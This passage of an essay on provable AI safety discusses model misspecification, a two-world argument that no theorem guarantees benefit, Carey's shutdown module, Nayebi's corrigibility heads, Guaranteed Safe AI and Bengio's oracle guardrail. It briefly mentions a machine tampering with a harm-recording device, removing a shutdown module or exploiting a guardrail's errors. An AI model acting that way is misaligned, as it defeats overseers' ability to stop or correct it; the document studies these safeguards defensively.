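The efficient case is narrow. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the natural shape when there are finitely many possible results) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In all these variants, even a machine given the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best worst-case action unless P = NP. In other problems, finding that action is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard. When the machine has only a short list of actions, however, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient.

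Agnostic learning, the usual alternative when a learner's class may not contain the truth, has similar problems. It assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that it is often computationally intractable even in simple prediction tasks, and that in reinforcement learning it usually also requires too much data. Partial hypotheses, by contrast, keep some structure that the learner can exploit.

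### Who chooses the set

In the hotel example, the answer changed twice as the set grew. A critic can fairly ask what the designer gains by choosing a set instead of a prior. Defenders reply that a single prior is a set with one member, and that using it assumes more knowledge than the designer has. That is a good reply when the designer knows a range but not an exact value, as with Alice's error rate, but the designer still has to decide where the range ends.

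Making the set as large as possible is not a solution. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that enlarging the set can lower but never raise the value the agent can guarantee, if its fear that the true model lies outside the set stays the same. They add that a larger set might reasonably reduce that fear, which could reverse the result. The largest sets also prevent learning. If an agent's probability for a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, it still does after any evidence that favours one hypothesis without ruling out the others, because updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. A slightly narrower range avoids this. If it starts at 1% to 99%, evidence that favours the hypothesis by a million to one raises the lower end to 99.99%.

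Infra-Bayesians can avoid choosing a single set of models by giving the machine many sets, large and small, and letting it learn which are true. The designer then needs only one of these sets to be a true and useful description, although every set the machine can hold still leaves something out.

Another option is to infer the set from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes deriving the credal set from the variation between several training sets collected under different conditions, and proves error bounds for models learned this way. If Alice's answers were wrong between 0 and 10% of the time on different past trips, Rob would have some basis for his range. Those trips would give him no basis for estimating her error rate after she had spent a year approving whatever he suggests, because none of them took place under that condition.

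## Whether robustness to misspecification can be proven

Worst-case planning protects people only if the machine's set of models includes a true one, and the other remedies so far rest on similar conditions. This pattern suggests a general argument that nobody can prove complete robustness:

1. Every benefit theorem covers some class of models.
2. A theorem that proves robustness to errors in those models covers a wider class.
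3. If the class contained every possible human and every possible world, no theorem could guarantee that any policy beats doing nothing.
4. A useful theorem must therefore leave something out, and whether the real world lies inside its class is an empirical question that the theorem can't answer.

This is a regress, because a proof that reality lies inside the wider class would need assumptions of its own.

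### Two worlds that look the same

The third step has a short proof. Suppose that worlds A and B give the machine the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever it does. These observations include everything people say, choose or press. But any history worth R to the person in world A is worth −R in world B.

A policy can respond only to what the machine observes, so it leads to the same histories with the same probabilities in both worlds. Let b be the policy's expected reward in world A minus the expected reward of doing nothing there. In world B both terms change sign, and the difference is −b. The benefit that the policy guarantees across both worlds is therefore

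min(b, −b) = −|b| ≤ 0

Doing nothing guarantees 0, and no policy guarantees more. Learning doesn't help, because a learning rule is part of the policy. Acting at random doesn't help either, because b is already an average.

Deference fails in the same way. Suppose that in world A an action is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10, and the person approves it only when it is worth 20. In world B she gives the same answers, but the action is worth −20 when she approves it and 10 when she refuses it.

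| What the machine does | Average value in world A | Average value in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 5 | −5 |
| Asks and does as she says | 10 | −10 |
| Asks and does the opposite | −5 | 5 |

Asking and obeying is the best of these policies in world A and the worst in world B.

The mirror image from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a person who approves exactly what harms her. She behaves the same as an ordinary person, so a theorem can exclude her only by assumption, however absurd she sounds. Even with mirror images excluded, the guarantee disappears if the class contains a single world in which doing anything at all sets off a disaster.

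### How much the argument proves

A theorem covers only the cases it assumes. A robustness result covers more cases, but the class for which it guarantees a benefit still has a boundary, even when the guarantee weakens gradually. Under Hansen and Sargent's penalty with λ = 10, for example, the bet on a roughly fair coin is worth at least 0.8 − 10 · KL, where KL is the divergence of the true coin from a fair one. This bound holds for every coin, but it guarantees a gain only if the divergence is below 0.08 nats.

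The two-world proof concerns worst cases. A theorem could instead guarantee a benefit on average over a prior. If world A has probability p, a policy's average benefit is (2p − 1) · b, which is 0.8b when p is 90%. But no observation can change p, because both worlds produce the same observations. The guarantee then depends on the prior instead of on excluding world B.

The fourth step describes the remaining question as empirical, which is slightly wrong because no experiment on behaviour could distinguish world A from world B. People reject world B because they know from their own experience that they usually say yes to things they want. This is a good reason, although a machine could not have derived it from behaviour alone. So the argument shows that a benefit theorem needs outside support, but not that such support is weak.

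Evidence rules out the perverse worlds that predict different observations, but not those that predict the same ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a realistic example. Under one theory, a warning signal means that harm has occurred, and under the other, it means that a device has recorded harm. As long as the device works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds stay where the prior set them. If the device fails, the data favour the theory about records, although people care about the harm itself.

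A cautious machine can still handle this pair of theories. If it considers both, and the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the device as harmful, it can avoid tampering. This works because the two theories agree about most other actions. A robust guarantee needs at least one policy that all the models in the class agree is better than doing nothing, and Worlds A and B have no such policy.

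Another objection is that a wider class is a weaker assumption and so more likely to be true. That is correct, but widening the class can also reduce the benefit that the theorem guarantees. Suppose a person can lose up to 20 if reality lies outside the class:

| Class | Probability that reality is inside | Benefit guaranteed inside | Lowest possible average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80% | 5 | 0 |
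| Wider | 95% | 3 | 1.85 |
| Widest | 99% | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Moving from the narrow class to the wider one is a real improvement here, but widening the class further loses most of that improvement. Robustness theorems can therefore be valuable even though none is complete. But the probabilities in the second column are judgements that the theorems don't supply.

Finally, designers can check some assumptions, such as whether the off switch works, and a machine can test whether its model is wrong while it operates. Passing these checks makes it more likely that reality is inside the class the theorem covers, but can't make it certain.

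### What an unproven assumption does to a proven risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to combine a calculated risk with doubt about the calculation. They were writing about scientific reports that give a tiny probability for a catastrophe, such as the destruction of the earth by a particle collider. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

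P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is flawed. The total probability of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

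A benefit theorem limits the probability of failure only when its assumptions are true, so a guaranteed upper bound on the overall probability has to count failure as certain when they are false. With 90% confidence in the assumptions and a proven failure rate of 0.1%, that bound is 0.9 × 0.1% + 10% = 10.09%.

| Confidence in the assumptions | Proven failure rate | Ceiling on failure |
|---|---|---|
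| 90% | 0.1% | 10.09% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 10.00009% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the ceiling by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising confidence from 90% to 99% lowers it by about nine points.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Software that checks proofs can almost eliminate calculation errors in a benefit theorem, but errors in the model are harder to exclude, even for careful experts with a great deal at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. A collider at Brookhaven ran for five years relying on a safety argument that treated the earth's survival as evidence of safety. The argument overlooked that anyone making it had to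 be on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were.

Any argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that having several independent arguments reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. This calculation requires arguments that fail for different reasons. Two theorems that both assume people press the switch when they should will fail together if that assumption is false, whereas a theorem about deference and a physical limit on the machine's power might not.

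Someone could also object that the formula rules out everything, since even dropping a pencil could cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel. Worlds A and B also cancel if they are equally likely, and the decision then depends on other hypotheses. This cancellation is a sensible reason to act, but it relies on a judgement about probabilities and gives no guarantee.

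### Resting safety on one small part

Carey's shutdown module is an attempt to depend on fewer assumptions. Carey accepts that some part of a system must work for any shutdown button to work, but objects to a button that fails if there is one serious error in the prior, the reward function or the machine's categories of action. The proposed design has three requirements, which should hold even if those other parts are wrong:

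- A small, verified module can override the machine's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The machine has some small incentive to keep it.

Relying on fewer assumptions makes it much more likely that all of them are true. If a safety argument needs 50 independent assumptions and each has a 99% chance of being true, there is only a 61% chance that all of them are true. With five such assumptions, the chance is 95%.

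The module also limits the damage when other assumptions fail. In the example with 90% confidence, suppose the module prevents failure in 95% of the cases where the theorem's assumptions are false. The ceiling then drops from 10.09% to 0.59%, a far larger reduction than any improvement to the theorem could achieve.

But verifying the module's code guarantees only the first requirement. The other two concern the incentives of the rest of the machine, which may be faulty. Carey considered making the machine exactly indifferent to shutdown by always rewarding it as much for shutting down as for continuing, but this often leaves its choice undefined. If it broke ties by obeying the human, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey does not present a system that meets all three requirements but thinks it feasible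 to describe one. The person also has to notice the problem and press the button in time, which the module can't ensure.

### A theorem that tolerates learning errors

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five separate goals, called heads. In descending order of weight, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a safety violation. Because the machine is rewarded for waiting, it defers regardless of what it believes about people's preferences and what it and the human can each see. This avoids the problem in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, where the machine had reason to act without asking.

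The heads don't have to be perfect. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

probability of a safety failure ≤ ε · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

A failure means the machine acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible. The number ε is the planner's error plus four times the largest error in the learned total utility, and the Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. If each margin is 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.3%.

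This is a real robustness theorem, and its wider class is all learned utilities within a certain distance of the intended one. That condition is demanding because it limits the largest error over every possible history, although Nayebi's abstract refers to heads with a small mean-squared error. Ordinary training keeps errors small only on average, and a planner may pick the option with the largest error, as in the earlier delivery example. Larger weights don't solve this, because they magnify the errors in the heads along with the margins.

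The theorem also assumes that the five heads describe what safety requires. Nayebi proves that a machine can be fully correctable without being beneficial, and beneficial without being fully correctable, so a proof of benefit needs two further assumptions. The first, Vigilance, is that the human switches the machine off whenever this is better in expectation, given what she knows. This excludes world B, where the human approves exactly what harms her. The second, Caution, is that being off is worth at least 0 on average.

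Nayebi's extension to many rounds has much narrower conditions than its description suggests. Each margin has to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ and the sum of the weights. Because the weights must be in a certain order with certain gaps between them, this is possible only if γ is below 0.1, so a reward one round later must count for less than a tenth as much as the same reward now. The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term per round and exceeds a billion over ten rounds.

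The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It requires the person's utility in each round to be at least B whenever the safety conditions hold, but B is also the highest utility the model allows. If her utility is exactly B every time, the formula permits no learning error. This is because the proof compares the machine's worst performance with the highest possible value of being off. A designer who knew that being off had only modest value could probably prove something more useful.

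Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate the safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the check takes a description of the environment as input, so its result may not hold if that description is wrong.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others including Russell and Bengio, proposes a general framework for safety proofs. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes how the system affects its environment; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper lists CIRL as one source of specifications, with "provably beneficial" as a natural requirement, and notes that this would need assumptions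 about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 is a black-box simulator, and level 2 is a learned generator of causal models that people can test against known ones. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models completely. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

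They suggest that engineers might use level 5 for sensors but not for social phenomena, and the two-world proof explains why. A claim such as "this program never sends an unencrypted message" depends only on the program, as long as the computer runs it correctly. Whether people are better off depends on the world, and no useful action by a machine can guarantee that they are in every world.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people with sets of possible behaviours instead of precise predictions, and proving that the result holds for every behaviour in the set. By their definition, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and err on the side of including too much where feasible. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proven property holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 0.1%,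 this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model of people. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the framework's co-authors, asks how to produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". The difficulty is serious because a set that covers everything people might do will include people who approve harmful actions, and excluding them needs a justification. A comment on the same post calls the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", and adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee.

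The complaint about monitoring is right only for an unconditional guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and having a trustworthy backup system that can take over, as a self-driving car would need. In Ord and colleagues' formula, monitoring reduces the probability of failure given that the assumptions are false, a probability that the proof doesn't change. Martinez Suñe, replying to another critic, Andrew Dickson, points out that the framework doesn't promise a 0% failure rate, because specifications can refer to probabilities. This answers an exaggerated account of the framework, but a proven probability also depends on the world model.

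Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy depends on assumptions that might be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is the strongest, and in making it they accept the regress argument. The second is less convincing, because a plan needs an accurate model only of the parts of the world it uses, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. People would also have to understand the proof's model well enough to trust it.

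Later work has moved towards problems where the proof depends less on people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI models were improving faster than expected. It turned to a broader toolkit for producing and checking proofs, with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading test case.

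A firewall is a sensible choice because its specification concerns messages and keys instead of human wishes. But some assumptions remain. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, wrote in May 2026 that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and that check observations against the environment model while a system runs. These tools are a good use of money because easier proofs lower only the proven failure rate, which the table of ceilings shows was already the smaller part of the risk.

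### A Bayesian oracle

Bengio and colleagues want to use data to select the world model. Their oracle estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The oracle assigns a posterior probability to each of many theories and bases its estimate on the plausible theory under which harm is most likely.

A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The true theory can lose probability through bad luck, but the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays plausible, the highest risk estimate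 among the plausible theories is at least the true risk.

The result doesn't require independent observations, and the oracle doesn't have to identify the true theory. But the true theory must have a positive prior, and the designer has to guess that prior to choose α. If the prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million.

The coin example shows what can happen when the learner's hypotheses don't include the truth. The learner considers only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The real coin is fair, and tails causes harm. With α at one in 100 million, the oracle at first relies on the 20% coin and puts the risk at 80%. After about 135 tosses that coin stops being plausible, and the estimate falls to 30%, although the true risk is 50%. A guardrail that blocks any estimated risk above 40% would therefore protect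 people at first but stop once it had more data.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game with ten options, where a reward above a limit causes an explosion. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost every action, and one with an α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. With a high α, the oracle also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. The true reward rule was always among the 1,024 candidates the oracle considered, so the experiment measures how much the agent loses when the guardrail is cautious, not the effect of misspecification.

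Each of the oracle's theories gives exact probabilities, and one of them has to be exactly right, whereas a world model made of sets is true as long as reality falls somewhere inside them. That is a more realistic requirement when modelling people. But engineers have to justify those sets, while the oracle can start with a huge list of theories and use data to rule out most of them. Bengio and colleagues name bounds based on partial theories as an open problem, and infra-Bayesian guarantees already combine learning with partial descriptions in simple settings. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the oracle's estimates.

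### Moving towards reality step by step

Russell planned to start from a simple setting and approach reality gradually. On this view, the regress argument sets an impossible standard. A theorem only has to remove one assumption that real people violate, and the next theorem can remove another.

Bridge building offers some evidence that engineers can make structures much safer without a theory that covers every conceivable design. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

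However, these results add assumptions as well as removing them, and a new theorem is more realistic only if the assumption it adds is more plausible than the one it removes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues removed the assistant's prior over preferences, but their assistant observes the true reward after every round, and their human has to run a prescribed algorithm. Nayebi made the machine's deference independent of its beliefs about people, but the result yields a benefit only if the human is vigilant.

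Bridge builders also learned from collapses that everyone could see. If an assistant slowly makes a person worse off while she approves of everything it does, nobody sees a failure to learn from, and after a large enough disaster there would be no chance to try again. Russell's slides suggest beginning with personal assistants and smart homes, and with simulations in which disasters hurt nobody. These would reveal many false assumptions with little harm, but less about errors that appear only when a machine is very capable or has worked with the same person for years.
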